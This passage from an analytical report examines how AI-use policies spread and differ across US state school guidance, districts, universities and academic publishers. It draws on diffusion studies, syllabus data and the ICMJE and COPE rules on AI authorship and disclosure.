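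Comparing wording can reveal unacknowledged copying. Besides the 6,239 shared ten-word phrases, Memon and colleagues found 88 pairs of nearly identical sentences across the documents. But states also share phrases when they quote the same federal law, and we can't tell from the documents' dates who copied from whom, because the study used only the latest versions. Oregon's text in the study, for example, dates from June 2026, when its writers had already had nearly three years to read other states' guidance.

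### Demographics, spending, party and region

If each state had written guidance for its own schools, the topics might reflect local conditions. Memon and colleagues tested this with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the states on some characteristic and checks whether those that mentioned a topic tend to rank higher or lower than those that did not. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the characteristic and the topic were unrelated, and researchers usually treat values below .05 as significant. The table shows eight of the 16 comparisons.

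| Topic in the guidance | State characteristic | Median where mentioned | Median where not mentioned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal or Indigenous communities | Native share of enrollment | 10.3% | 0.4% | .001 |
| Rural or underserved learners | Rural share of population | 16.6% | 28.1% | .18 |
| English learners | English learners' share of pupils | 9.4% | 7.3% | .35 |
| Pupils with disabilities | Share of pupils served under disability law | 15.2% | 16.6% | .83 |
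| Equity of access | Households with broadband | 91.8% | 91.2% | .52 |
| Professional development | Spending per pupil | $17,181 | $13,622 | .48 |
| Equity of access | Democratic share of legislative seats | 49.1% | 32.6% | .45 |
| Rural or underserved learners | Democratic share of legislative seats | 62.5% | 38.1% | .051 |

Only the result for Native enrollment was significant. If the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value falling below .05 by luck would be about 56 per cent. But this p-value of .001 also passes the threshold of about .003 that corrects for running 16 tests, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. TeachAI's model policy has no passage on tribal communities, which suggests that states with many Native pupils added the subject themselves.

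The other 15 results don't rule out real effects of party or money, because a sample of 36 is too small to detect them. Thirty-three of the 36 documents mentioned professional development, so the spending comparison for that topic was between 33 states and three, and only a very large difference could have been significant. States that mentioned rural learners had a median Democratic share 24 points higher than the rest, and that difference narrowly missed significance. The tests also cover only which topics the guidance mentioned, not whether a state issued any, because the study left out the 15 states that had issued none.

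Region made no difference either. States in the same census region had almost the same average source similarity as states in different regions (a difference of −0.005, p = .75). In older studies of policy diffusion, states often followed their neighbours. Distance may have mattered so little here because a free online toolkit is equally available to every state.

### Copying or reacting alike

The 36 education departments' guidance would have had much in common even if they had never seen each other's work, because they all faced the same technology, similar complaints about cheating and the same federal privacy laws. The difficulty of separating common causes from borrowing is known as Galton's problem. In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies and treated each society as separate evidence. The statistician Francis Galton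 objected that some of them might have inherited or borrowed their customs from the same source, in which case Tylor had counted one case several times.

Galton's objection also applies to the tests of state characteristics, which treat the 36 documents as independent. If ten states took a passage from TeachAI, the passage is evidence of one decision by TeachAI's writers and ten decisions to accept it. For example, the appendix to the study by Memon and colleagues reports that both coders had marked Delaware's guidance as not discussing deepfakes until the AI check found a sentence about people using AI to manipulate media and impersonate others. That sentence appears word for word in TeachAI's toolkit. Delaware was therefore coded as covering deepfakes because of a borrowed sentence, and anyone who saw only the coding would think the state had raised the issue independently. Copying can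 also spread a template's omissions.

States may cover the same subject without copying, since any state subject to FERPA would be likely to write about privacy. Long runs of identical words are much stronger evidence of copying, and so is the same list of principles in the same order, as in Wyoming. Credits and licence notices confirm copying for the passages they cover. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* examined more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions. The comparison with school guidance is rough because the bills covered many other subjects, but it suggests that a shared technology does not by itself lead states to write the same sentences.

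Copied wording does not show what a state would have done without the template. West Virginia's department took from TeachAI the rule that teachers decide when pupils may use AI. TeachAI wrote its toolkit for schools, but the US universities that Mehreen and colleagues studied gave students much the same instruction, so West Virginia might well have arrived at the same rule in its own words. The template explains the phrasing and may explain how soon the guidance appeared, but its effect on the rule itself is uncertain.

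### The event-history model

The event-history model is a standard method in political science for estimating how much a state's own traits and its peers' actions each contribute to a decision. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, trace it to a 1990 study of state lotteries by Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry. Earlier researchers had tended to study one influence or the other, while the model puts both into one equation. Shipan and Volden took the same approach with cities in their study of antismoking laws.

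The data contain one row for each state in each period, such as a year. The outcome is 0 in every period before the state adopts the policy and 1 in the period when it does. After that the state leaves the data, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. States that never adopt stay in until the end. The model then estimates the hazard, h, which is the probability that a state adopts in a given period if it has not done so already. A common form is:

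ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + bX + cN

Here X is a trait of the state, such as its spending per pupil, and N is the number of its peers that have already adopted. The baseline, a, can change from one period to the next, so it captures whatever affects all states at once. The data determine b and c. If c is clearly above zero, states are more likely to adopt when more of their peers have, even among states with the same measured traits.

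Suppose a state with no adopting peers has a 10 per cent chance of issuing AI guidance this year, and c is 0.5. Its odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Each adopting peer multiplies the odds by e to the power 0.5, about 1.65, so three peers raise them to 0.498, a probability of 33 per cent. In the lottery study, states were more likely to adopt a lottery when neighbouring states had one, and electoral politics and poor public finances also mattered.

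The model does not completely remove Galton's problem. If neighbouring states are alike in some unmeasured way, c will include the effect of that similarity, which will look like influence. The model also can't isolate the effect of TeachAI's toolkit, which did not come from a peer state. Every state gained access to it at the same time, so its effect would be part of the baseline. To estimate it, a researcher would need a measure of each state's exposure, such as whether its department had joined TeachAI's work, as West Virginia's had. Even that measure could mislead, because departments already planning guidance may have been the most likely to join.

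No one appears to have published an event-history model of AI-use rules in schools, and Memon and colleagues leave the question of how the rules spread to future work. The nearest research concerns state laws on AI in general. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) examined economic, political and diffusion-related explanations for which states had adopted AI laws. They found adoption less likely where unemployment and inflation were high and more likely where Democrats controlled the state government. In a separate project on more than 1,100 AI bills, UC Davis researchers are still studying whether states influence their neighbours, according to the university's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

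Enough states have now issued school guidance to make such a model worth trying. Mallinson and Jansa have seen early diffusion studies that relied on only eight to 12 adoptions, and they warn that the results can change drastically when a few more states adopt. In one case, researchers found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when they added later adoptions. School guidance is past that early stage, with 35 states having issued it and 15 still to act. But a researcher would first need to find out when each state acted. Memon and colleagues studied 36 documents, 72 per cent of which have no version history, and could not establish when some of them first appeared.

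Such a model would explain when states issued guidance, but not why their guidance is alike. Mallinson and Jansa describe a version for explaining similarity, which uses pairs of states and sets the outcome to 1 when one state's policy moves towards the other's. Applying it to school guidance would require the earlier versions of each document as well as the current ones.

### Districts and classrooms

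State documents share sources and wording, but the rules pupils face vary much more. *Study* (Britten, 2026), an article for the education news site EdSurge, sorted the policies of 122 school districts and individual schools in 38 states into five levels of permissiveness.

| Level | Typical policy | Share of the 122 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI encouraged | Promotes AI for learning and gives pupils and staff open access | 3.3% |
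| 2. Guided integration | Sets out approved uses in a formal framework | 27.9% |
| 3. Teacher-directed | Allows AI only when the teacher authorizes it | 44.3% |
| 4. Restrictive | Limits AI tightly, with a focus on cheating and penalties | 17.2% |
| 5. Prohibited | Bans AI or treats its use as plagiarism | 7.4% |

Levels 3 and 4 differ little, because level 4 also includes policies that allow AI only with a teacher's permission. Together they account for 75 of the 122 policies, and many of those 75 probably require permission and differ mainly in tone. The sample is also not representative, with an average of only about three districts or schools per state. Texas has an average level of 5.0, which would mean that every Texas policy in the sample was a ban, but Houston's school district, one of the largest in the country, gives its students a version of ChatGPT.

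About 63 per cent of the 122 districts and schools were in states with official guidance, but only 19 (15.6 per cent) referred to state guidance in their own policies. Even if all 19 were in states with guidance, about three-quarters of the roughly 77 places in those states did not mention it. Some may have copied it without saying so. State guidance is written for administrators and teachers, and only 22 per cent of it addresses students directly, whereas students were the main audience for 65 per cent of the local policies, and a student handbook has little reason to cite a document about staff training and buying software.

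Britten also found regional differences that did not appear in the states' choice of sources. Policies in the Midwest averaged 3.2 on the five-level scale, and those in the Northeast averaged 2.7. Janice Mak of Arizona State University described a late-2025 survey of state school board members in Mississippi Free Press. One respondent wrote that their state had an AI toolkit "but policies are all local", and another reported that some districts in their state had banned generative AI.

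Districts that take advice from the same company can still adopt different rules. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Chicago and Houston both consulted the company AI for Education on the guidebooks they released in 2024. The company has helped more than 40 districts write guidelines. Chicago's list of approved tools leaves out ChatGPT, while Houston formed a partnership with its maker, OpenAI. Houston pupils aged 14 or over may use approved tools if their parents consent and their teacher agrees, and younger pupils may use them only under supervision. Katy, a district just outside Houston, announced in July 2026 that it would ban generative AI tools from kindergarten to sixth grade.

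Some large districts have been slow to publish AI guidance. New York City, which lifted its ban on ChatGPT in 2023, published a draft policy in March 2026 that sorted AI uses into green, yellow and red. It paused the plan after hundreds of parents objected, and had not released new rules by the end of August. Miami-Dade's school board, in Florida, ordered guidance in August 2025. A year later none appeared to be public, although the district had offered Google's Gemini chatbot to its high school students.

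Orange County, also in Florida, approved a policy in summer 2026 that allows AI for research but not for producing graded work, and made teachers responsible for classroom guidelines. This is close to the rule in TeachAI's template and is the most common approach in Britten's sample. When states and districts copy such a rule, their documents become more alike, but classrooms become less alike because each teacher decides what to allow.

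Many teachers make that decision with little help. In a 2026 Gallup survey that Memon and colleagues cite, 18 per cent of teachers had received formal guidance on AI from school administrators, although 59 per cent of educators in related Gallup surveys used it for their work. The 18 per cent would not include teachers who had only read the state's document on their own. In a 2025 survey that Mills Rodrigo reports, 60 per cent of educators called their district's policies unclear. Help may also depend on money. Mak cites data from the research organization RAND showing that teachers and principals in higher-poverty schools were about half as likely to receive guidance on AI.

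Pupils are often unsure of the rules too. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,017 American teenagers in 2026 and found that 70 per cent used AI for schoolwork. Only 44 per cent had received guidance on when to use it for an assignment, and 35 per cent said they did not understand their school's rules.

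## Why university rules agree at the top and differ between courses

Universities leave decisions about AI to teachers even more openly than school districts do. Usually within limits, a university's central offices can delegate these decisions to a school or department, which can then delegate them to the instructor of each course. Courses at the same university can therefore have opposite rules, even when the university's published documents are similar to those of other universities.

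### From the central office to the syllabus

Central offices write the principles that apply to the whole university. The provost, the chief academic officer, usually covers coursework and academic integrity, and the information technology (IT) department covers data and software. These principles address questions such as whether staff may paste student records into a chatbot, which AI tools the university has approved, and whether students should disclose AI use.

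A school or department may then add rules for its own work. For example, *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (LaFrance, 2026) describes how the University of Georgia's Graduate School restricts AI in theses and dissertations unless the student has explicit approval. Many schools add no rules and leave the decision to the instructor.

The instructor sets the rule on AI use in the course syllabus. Many universities supply sample statements that range from a ban to conditional permission to open use, so two instructors at the same university can set opposite rules and both follow its guidance. If another university offers a similar range, the two universities' documents will look alike, but courses will differ at both.

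Such ranges appear to be common. Mehreen and colleagues sorted the passages in their 694 documents into nine recurring rules. One bans students from generating any content with AI, and another allows AI for specified purposes, such as brainstorming. Each of these two rules appeared at 91 of the 101 universities, so at least 81 universities published both. Some of these pairs may come from different schools within a university, but teaching centres, which help staff to design courses, issued more of the documents than any other type of office. At least one published example is clearly sample syllabus text, since it begins "Students must obtain permission from me". AI agents labelled most of the passages, and a researcher who checked 342 labels accepted 331.

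### What 50 flagship universities share

LaFrance compared the flagship, or leading public university, of each of the 50 US states. LaFrance collected their public documents in January 2025 and updated the collection that August, for a total of about 400 items, or roughly eight per campus.

| Feature of the university's public documents | Universities (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Instructors decide on AI use in their courses | 50 |
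| Guidance on data protection or approved tools | 46 |
| Sample syllabus statements | 44 |
| AI guidance from the IT department | 42 |
| Disclosure recommended, or left to instructors | 34 |
| Guidance on AI in research | 33 |
| AI named in the academic integrity code | 17 |
| Disclosure required | 15 |

The flagships agree on who decides about coursework, and nearly all of them have guidance on data or tools. They agree less on what students must do, since only 15 require disclosure. The 33 universities whose integrity codes do not name AI rely on older rules against unauthorized assistance, so whether a student has committed an offence often depends on what the instructor authorized.

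Universities also differ in their attitudes to AI. LaFrance judged the overall tone of the main documents to be balanced at 32 universities, focused on innovation at ten and restrictive at eight. Ohio State University, one of the ten, has committed to making every student in the class of 2029 fluent in AI. The University of Idaho's guidance recommended against having a specific AI policy. These three figures are less reliable than the simple counts in the table, because LaFrance coded the documents alone and tone is a matter of judgement.

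Delegation may also explain why weak words outnumbered strong ones in 95 per cent of the university policies that Manikonda and Outlaw collected. A university that leaves the decision to instructors has little need for strong words of its own. The preference for flexible wording extends beyond the United States. *Comparative Analysis Of Institutional Perceptions Of Artificial Intelligence In University Education* (Byun, 2026) analysed the public policies of 37 of the world's top 100 universities and found that most favoured neutral, flexible frameworks over bans or active encouragement.

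Counts of instructor discretion from before 2025 are lower and are now mainly of historical interest. Mehreen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and others, which found that more than half of the top 100 US universities left the decision to instructors. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) put the share at about 70 per cent of 31 leading US universities, using documents issued by November 2024. Delegation may have spread since then, but the studies also define it differently. Li and colleagues looked for universities that gave instructors the authority to permit or restrict AI, while Mehreen and colleagues looked for advice to check with the instructor, which is easier to find.

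The result also depends on how many documents a researcher reads from each university. In *Beyond Detection*, Díaz, Linio and colleagues (2026) analysed 91 university policies, 75 of them from the United States, and found that only 30 usually delegated decisions to the instructor. Their collection appears to contain one policy per university, so it would miss a university that delegated through a different document.

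### Few rules for whole disciplines

Schools and departments could make courses in the same field more alike by writing rules for the whole discipline, but few business schools have done so. Among the 130 universities in Manikonda and Outlaw's study, only eight had a business school with its own AI policy, usually one unlike the university's. Those eight, at Berkeley, Columbia, Dartmouth, Harvard, Michigan, MIT, Northwestern and Pennsylvania, are among the best-known business schools in the country. Schools with fewer resources may rely on the university's policy. The count would miss policies that a school keeps on an internal site.

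Medicine has more rules of its own. Mehreen and colleagues found 72 AI documents from medical and health-profession units at 40 of the 101 universities they studied. The contrast with business schools is only approximate because the sample consists of highly ranked universities. But medical schools also have patients' records to protect, so they have a reason to write rules early.

In Canada, Ho and colleagues found that 17 of 27 institutions expected programmes or disciplines to adapt the general rules. McMaster University directs instructors to norms that programmes set with their department chairs. Red River College Polytechnic asks programmes to consult industry partners and Knowledge Keepers, who hold traditional knowledge in Indigenous communities. But the central guidance gave computing programmes little to adapt. Only 12 of the 27 institutions mentioned code, and none named an AI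 coding assistant or gave substantive advice on how students should credit generated code. Ho and colleagues excluded department pages, where such advice might appear. Where departments don't give it, each computing instructor has to decide what help students may accept from an AI tool built into their code editor.

Departments have found it hard to agree on shared rules. When asked how university policies affected them, several programming instructors in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) described departmental meetings about AI that had not yet produced shared guidelines. In focus groups for *STEM Faculty Perspectives on Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026), science and engineering teachers asked for institutional syllabus templates and for departments or colleges to align the rules across courses that students take in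 sequence. Templates would save time, but one that offers a choice between a ban and open use would leave the courses as different as before.

### Isomorphism, learning or law

LaFrance considers the similarity among the flagships consistent with isomorphism, the process by which organizations under common pressures become more alike. All 50 are public universities that answer to a state, compete for reputation and faced the same new technology. But LaFrance's documents come from a single eight-month period, so they cannot show whether the universities had become more alike.

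The universities may have been alike from the start. American instructors already decided whether students could use a calculator in an exam or work together on homework, so letting them decide about AI required no new arrangement. LaFrance's own analysis supports this explanation. LaFrance uses a 1983 model by Burton Clark, in which the state, the market and academics share authority over higher education, and concludes that AI has reinforced the existing division of authority. If so, universities could have reached the same arrangement without copying each other.

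Shared legal duties also explain some of the similarity. FERPA, the federal student-privacy law, applies to all 50 universities. They may also have duties under the health-privacy law HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial data. These laws give universities a common reason to restrict what staff put into a chatbot, and 46 of the 50 have guidance on data or tools. The laws do not determine whether a history student may keep an AI-drafted paragraph, and universities leave room for different answers to such questions. Because the laws predate generative AI, universities had to work out how to apply them, and some may have copied another university's solution, such as a list of approved tools.

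Mehreen and colleagues searched several offices at each university and found a rule against sharing confidential information with AI at 92 of 101. Only 13 of the 91 policies that Díaz and colleagues collected addressed data protection, which seems to contradict the legal explanation. But these were mostly teaching policies, and at the flagships the IT department often published the data rules.

Universities plausibly came to share their caution about AI-detection software by learning from each other's results. LaFrance found widespread advice against basing a misconduct decision solely on a detector's output. In Canada, the British Columbia Institute of Technology stopped using the detector in Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking service, in 2023, and the University of Waterloo did the same in 2025. But a university could instead have learned from its own mistaken accusations or from published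 research on error rates. Learning from other universities is a weaker explanation for delegation, because universities adopted it before anyone could compare how students fared under course-level and university-wide rules.

Universities in some countries let instructors decide on AI use far more often than those in others, which suggests that delegation depends on existing authority and not only on the technology. Li and colleagues examined 31 leading universities in the United States, 37 in Japan and 42 in China. All 31 US universities had published guidelines, compared with 27 in Japan and six in China. Among those with guidelines, instructors had authority over AI use at about 70 per cent in the United States, 50 to 60 per cent in Japan and under 20 per cent in China.

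The Chinese figure corresponds to at most one university, and all the documents date from 2024 or earlier, but the order still matches how centralized each system is. Japanese guidelines often cited the education ministry, while US universities referred to research and to one another. Those references to one another are the best evidence that US universities copied each other, although a university can cite another's page without adopting its rule.

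Another possibility is that universities copied the most prestigious institutions. Chan (2026), in *How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education*, scored the top 100 universities in the Times Higher Education world ranking on 20 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a university had an AI degree, a research centre or a policy for students. Indicators of deep change count three points, structural ones two and symbolic ones one. The score is the points a university earns divided by the points available:

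score = Σ(wᵢxᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the university has feature i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. If the only indicators were an AI literacy requirement (weight 3), a research centre (2) and a student group (1), a university with the last two would score 3/6, or 0.5.

The scores had almost no correlation with world rank (r = 0.04), and Chan concluded that prestige does not drive adoption. But this is little evidence about imitation, because if lower-ranked universities had successfully copied the leaders, all of them would have similar scores and the correlation would also be close to zero. The sample also includes only prestigious universities, and most of the indicators concern degrees, research and services rather than rules for students.

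The index is more useful for showing where universities differ in adopting AI. All 100 had an AI task force and a master's degree in AI, but only 12 had an executive in charge of AI, and about 5 per cent required at least some undergraduates to take an introductory AI course. The average score was 0.63 in North America, 0.51 in Europe and 0.50 in Asia. Chan read only English-language pages and treated anything missing from a website as absent, which may have lowered the scores of universities that publish mainly in other languages.

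The most likely reason US universities leave AI rules to instructors is that instructors already had authority over their courses. Shared legal duties help explain why the universities' data rules are similar. Universities may also have copied much of their wording from each other, especially in sample syllabus statements. Testing that would require dated versions of each university's text, as it would for the states' school guidance.

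### What happened in one university's courses

*From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) tracked how instructors used their delegated authority at a small private university, apparently St. John Fisher University in Rochester, New York, where Sabourin is an administrator. Coders compared more than 3,300 syllabuses from five semesters with the university's standard AI text.

In 2023–24 that text was the same in every course, except that instructors chose one of three statements, which prohibited, permitted or required AI use. Even where AI use was "permitted", students had to email the instructor their plans and wait for approval.

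In fall 2023, 315 of the 550 syllabuses with an AI statement prohibited AI, 221 permitted it and 14 required it. The chance that two of these courses picked at random had different rules was about 51 per cent (1 − (0.573² + 0.402² + 0.025²)). If a student took five of these courses at random, the chance that all five had the same rule was about 7 per cent. The university's standard text does not show this variation.

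For fall 2024, the university replaced the single choice with rules for individual assignments. Instructors described where in a course AI was required, allowed or prohibited, so one syllabus could fall into several categories.

| Share of syllabuses | Fall 2023 | Spring 2024 | Fall 2024 | Spring 2025 | Fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited throughout | 57% | 52% | 32% | 34% | 23% |
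| AI prohibited for at least some work | 57% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 59% |
| AI allowed for at least some work | 40% | 45% | 63% | 62% | 71% |
| AI required for at least some work | 3% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 8% |

Blanket bans fell from 57 to 23 per cent, but 20 points of that drop came in the semester when the form changed. Before then, an instructor who wanted no AI in essays but did not mind it in practice exercises had to choose a single statement for the whole course. Some of the apparent relaxation probably came from the new form letting such instructors describe their rules more accurately. The share of courses with at least some prohibition stayed at 52 per cent when the form changed and had risen to 59 per cent by fall 2025.

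The later figures are better evidence that instructors changed their minds, because the form stayed the same. Blanket bans went from 32 per cent of syllabuses in fall 2024 to 34 per cent the next spring and 23 per cent in fall 2025. (The paper's counts for fall 2025, 189 of 866 syllabuses, give 22 per cent.) These bans also covered less than the earlier ones, because from fall 2024 the university allowed students in every course to use AI on their own to study, explore course topics and brainstorm.

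The number of syllabuses that required AI rose from 14 to 79, which Sabourin describes as a more than five-fold increase. The total number of syllabuses also grew, so the share requiring AI rose only about three and a half times. The early percentages also leave out courses with no AI statement. Including those 107 courses lowers the share of blanket bans in fall 2023 from 57 to 48 per cent. By fall 2025 only 23 courses had no statement, so the university had largely fixed the lack of AI statements, though the rules still differed between courses.

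### The case for delegation and the case against it

Supporters of delegation argue that the same use of AI can undermine one course and be harmless in another. A student who asks AI to write an essay may not practise the skill that a composition course teaches, while a statistics student who uses it to fix a plotting command may lose little. *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026) found that the Texas university's syllabuses treated tasks very differently. Among policies that mentioned each task, 79 per cent banned AI for drafting or revising, 65 per cent for reasoning and problem-solving, 20 per cent for coding and technical work, and 17 per cent for editing or proofreading, Times Higher Education reported. These percentages don't cover all courses, and instructors who mention a task may do so because they have strong views on it. Even so, a university-wide ban or permission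 would go against the judgement of many instructors.

Academic freedom, the principle that scholars decide how to teach and what to research, is another reason to delegate. Instructors can also revise a syllabus every term, while a university policy may need a committee's approval and be out of date by the time it passes. Courses can still become more alike when instructors decide separately. In Chirikov's data, the share of the university's syllabuses asking students to credit their AI use rose from 1 per cent in early 2023 to 29 per cent by the end of 2025, though instructors still differed over what to allow.

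The strongest argument against delegation is that some instructors don't state a rule. Poudyal points out that students told to ask the educator have no default until the educator answers. In Canada, Ho and colleagues found that four of 13 polytechnics and nine of 14 research universities left the decision to instructors without a default. McGill University states that there should be no default assumption. A McGill student whose instructor is silent must therefore ask, and LaFrance observes that asking comes more easily to students who already know how a university works. Only 19 of the 50 flagships' documents mentioned equity or access. Students also have to keep track of a different rule for each course.

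Delegation also moves work to instructors. An instructor who requires students to ask permission for each assignment could face 450 requests in a course with 150 students and three assignments. *To Police or to Guide* (Gu and Santo, 2026) reports interviews with 13 US computer science instructors. They recognized that AI could harm learning, but their policies mainly tried to make assessments AI-proof, for example by returning to paper exams. They reported extra work policing students and worse relationships with them. Thirteen interviews in one discipline cannot show how common these problems are. A university-wide rule would also need someone to enforce it, but it would spare each instructor the work of writing and defending a separate one.

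A university can let instructors set their own AI rules and still provide for courses where the instructor sets none. Western, Queen's and Dalhousie universities in Canada require AI statements in course outlines, so every instructor has to take a position. Twelve of the 27 Canadian institutions instead forbid AI unless the instructor permits it. This gives students a clear answer, but they may be barred from using AI only because an instructor forgot to address it. If the default permitted AI, an instructor who forgot to set a rule might find too late that students had used it on work meant to test unaided writing. LaFrance recommends a narrower common minimum, covering how students disclose and credit AI use and their responsibility for what they submit, with instructors free to be stricter or more permissive.

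One programming instructor in the study of barriers described a university with a "two-lane" policy. Instructors there set the AI rules for supervised assessments but must let students use any tool for unsupervised work. Students therefore know the rule for every take-home assignment, even when the instructor has said nothing. An instructor who wants them to work without AI has to supervise the assessment.

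## How journals and publishers came to share a core rule

Journal editors have long had outside codes to consult, whereas a university instructor can set a rule on AI without consulting anyone off campus. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of general medical journal editors, publishes recommendations on authorship, misconduct and the reporting of research, and many medical journals adopt them as their own rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose members include journals and publishers in every discipline, gives similar advice. Both took positions on generative AI in the first half of 2023, and the core of those positions has hardly changed since. An AI tool cannot be an author, the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, and they must disclose how they used AI.

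### How a code reaches a journal

ICMJE and COPE have no direct power over authors, so their texts are only guidance until a journal puts them into its instructions. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, part of a section dating from January 2026, ICMJE tells journals to have an AI policy that follows its principles and to make authors, reviewers and editors aware of it.

Some publishers acknowledge where their rule came from. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, the rule of the Canadian health publisher Longwoods, says it is adapted from ICMJE's recommendations, and several of its sentences match ICMJE's almost word for word. The French publisher EDP Sciences announced that it was aligning itself with COPE and repeated COPE's reasons for refusing AI authors.

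Large publishers can spread the core rule much faster, because one central policy covers all their titles. Elsevier and Springer Nature each publish roughly 3,000 journals. Journals outside these companies also borrow from their policies. *Generative AI Policies*, on the journal site of Jenderal Soedirman University in Indonesia, shares with Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* a long clause about AI tools whose terms could restrict later publication. Both texts exempt basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation from disclosure. Elsevier's then adds that authors should disclose substantive changes an AI tool makes to sentence structure, while the Indonesian text moves on to research methods. The journal probably copied an earlier Elsevier policy, and the two texts will differ more if Elsevier revises its policy again and the journal doesn't update its own.

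The editors' bodies also cite one another. COPE presented its position as joining those of the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) and the JAMA Network, a family of American medical journals. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE), in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), referred editors to WAME, ICMJE and the publishers' trade association STM for guidance on authorship. Codes that share a clause are therefore not independent judgements, which is Galton's problem again. This mutual citation is also close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by normative pressure.

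Nobody can say exactly how many journals follow these codes. Until May 2025, ICMJE published a list of journals that claimed to follow its recommendations. Even a complete list would not have settled the number, because a journal could claim to follow ICMJE without updating its instructions on AI.

### The case for each part of the core

The rule against AI authors follows from a definition of authorship older than ChatGPT. Under ICMJE's recommendations, an author must contribute substantially to the work, help to draft or critically revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A chatbot could arguably meet the first two conditions, since it can suggest an analysis and draft a discussion. But ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* excludes AI tools because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. COPE adds that a tool is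 not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

One objection is that authorship also gives credit, so omitting a major contributor misleads readers about who did the work. Disclosure meets much of this objection by recording the tool's contribution without implying that the tool can be held responsible for it. The refusal to list AI tools as authors was also easy to agree on, because honest researchers can comply with almost no effort and an editor can often spot a breach by reading the author list.

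If an AI tool cannot be held responsible for an error, a person must be. ICMJE warns that AI can produce text that sounds authoritative but is wrong, incomplete or biased, and that it may reuse other people's material without attribution. Authors must therefore check the output, cite the proper sources and be able to vouch that the paper contains no plagiarism. They are responsible for any invented reference they submit, even if a chatbot produced it, and Elsevier warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection. This part of the core rule is the easiest to apply when nobody knows whether the authors used AI, because an invented reference is a fault whether a person or a machine made it up.

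Disclosure is harder to defend and enforce. Leung (2026), writing for the publisher JMIR in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, argues that researchers should report an AI tool as rigorously as any other research instrument, since how they used it and checked its output affects how far others can trust the work. Under ICMJE's recommendations, failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. But the rule depends on authors' honesty, and ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that some authors may not admit AI use even when asked.

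Others may also think less of authors who disclose AI use. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,600 researchers by Oxford University Press. Respondents strongly supported disclosure, yet 74 per cent were unclear about what they should disclose, and 44 per cent worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work. One admitted trying to make any AI use undetectable for that reason. Oxford University Press had a new policy to promote, but the finding is not flattering to publishers, who had had more than three years to make their rules clear.

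### How *Science* moved towards the model

The journal *Science* began with a stricter rule than ICMJE's or COPE's. In January 2023 its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced that authors could not use text, figures or images from ChatGPT or similar tools, that an AI program could not be an author, and that a breach would count as scientific misconduct. ICMJE's first AI guidance, added that May, allowed AI use if authors disclosed it in both the cover letter and the paper.

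In November 2023 *Science* adopted much the same arrangement. It dropped its ban on AI-generated text and let authors use AI in research or writing if they declared it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods section. It still refused to accept AI as an author, and it barred AI-generated images and other multimedia unless the editors gave explicit permission.

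This is only partly delta-convergence, or movement towards an exemplary policy. *Science* asked for full prompts, which went beyond ICMJE's recommendation to disclose the tool and its purpose. The sequence also doesn't prove that *Science* copied the code, because its editors could have learned from ten months of their own submissions that the ban was hard to enforce.

### What 163 publishers allowed in 2023

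In *Policies on Artificial Intelligence Among Academic Publishers*, a study for the 2025 Peer Review Congress, Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues searched for the public AI policies of 163 members of STM, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers. They gathered the policies between September and December 2023, while *Science* was changing its rule. Two people independently extracted the contents, and a third settled disagreements.

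Only 56 of the 163 publishers (34 per cent) had a public policy on authors' use of generative AI. None of the 56 allowed an AI tool to be an author, and 49 required disclosure. Four prohibited generative AI in manuscript preparation altogether. A publisher with a total ban has little need for a disclosure rule, so perhaps only three publishers allowed some AI use without requiring authors to declare it.

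The publishers did not agree on particular tasks. Of the 56, 33 allowed AI for drafting sections other than the methods, such as introductions. Four banned AI entirely, and the other 19 did not clearly allow such drafting. Only 18 allowed AI in research methods, such as data analysis. This lower number may not reflect stricter rules, because many publishers may not have mentioned research methods, which journals traditionally leave to reviewers. Only 15 publishers mentioned proofreading, the most ordinary use, in their policies.

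The audit counts a small society press and a company with thousands of journals as one publisher each, so it cannot show what the typical author faced. Its figures are also three years old, and a later study of 5,114 journals found that about 70 per cent had an AI policy. The audit does show that the publishers that acted early already shared the core rule, while two-thirds had not yet published a policy. The chance that two publishers picked at random from the 163 both had a policy was only about 12 per cent.

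### The same manuscript under current rules

Most of the largest publishers now have detailed policies, and several revised them in the second half of 2026. Elsevier explained its changes on 18 August, and Oxford University Press and Springer Nature announced theirs on 10 September. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the JAMA Network issued new guidance in August that gives reasons for the uses it prohibits. PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, has also updated its policies, which Routledge (2026) described on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

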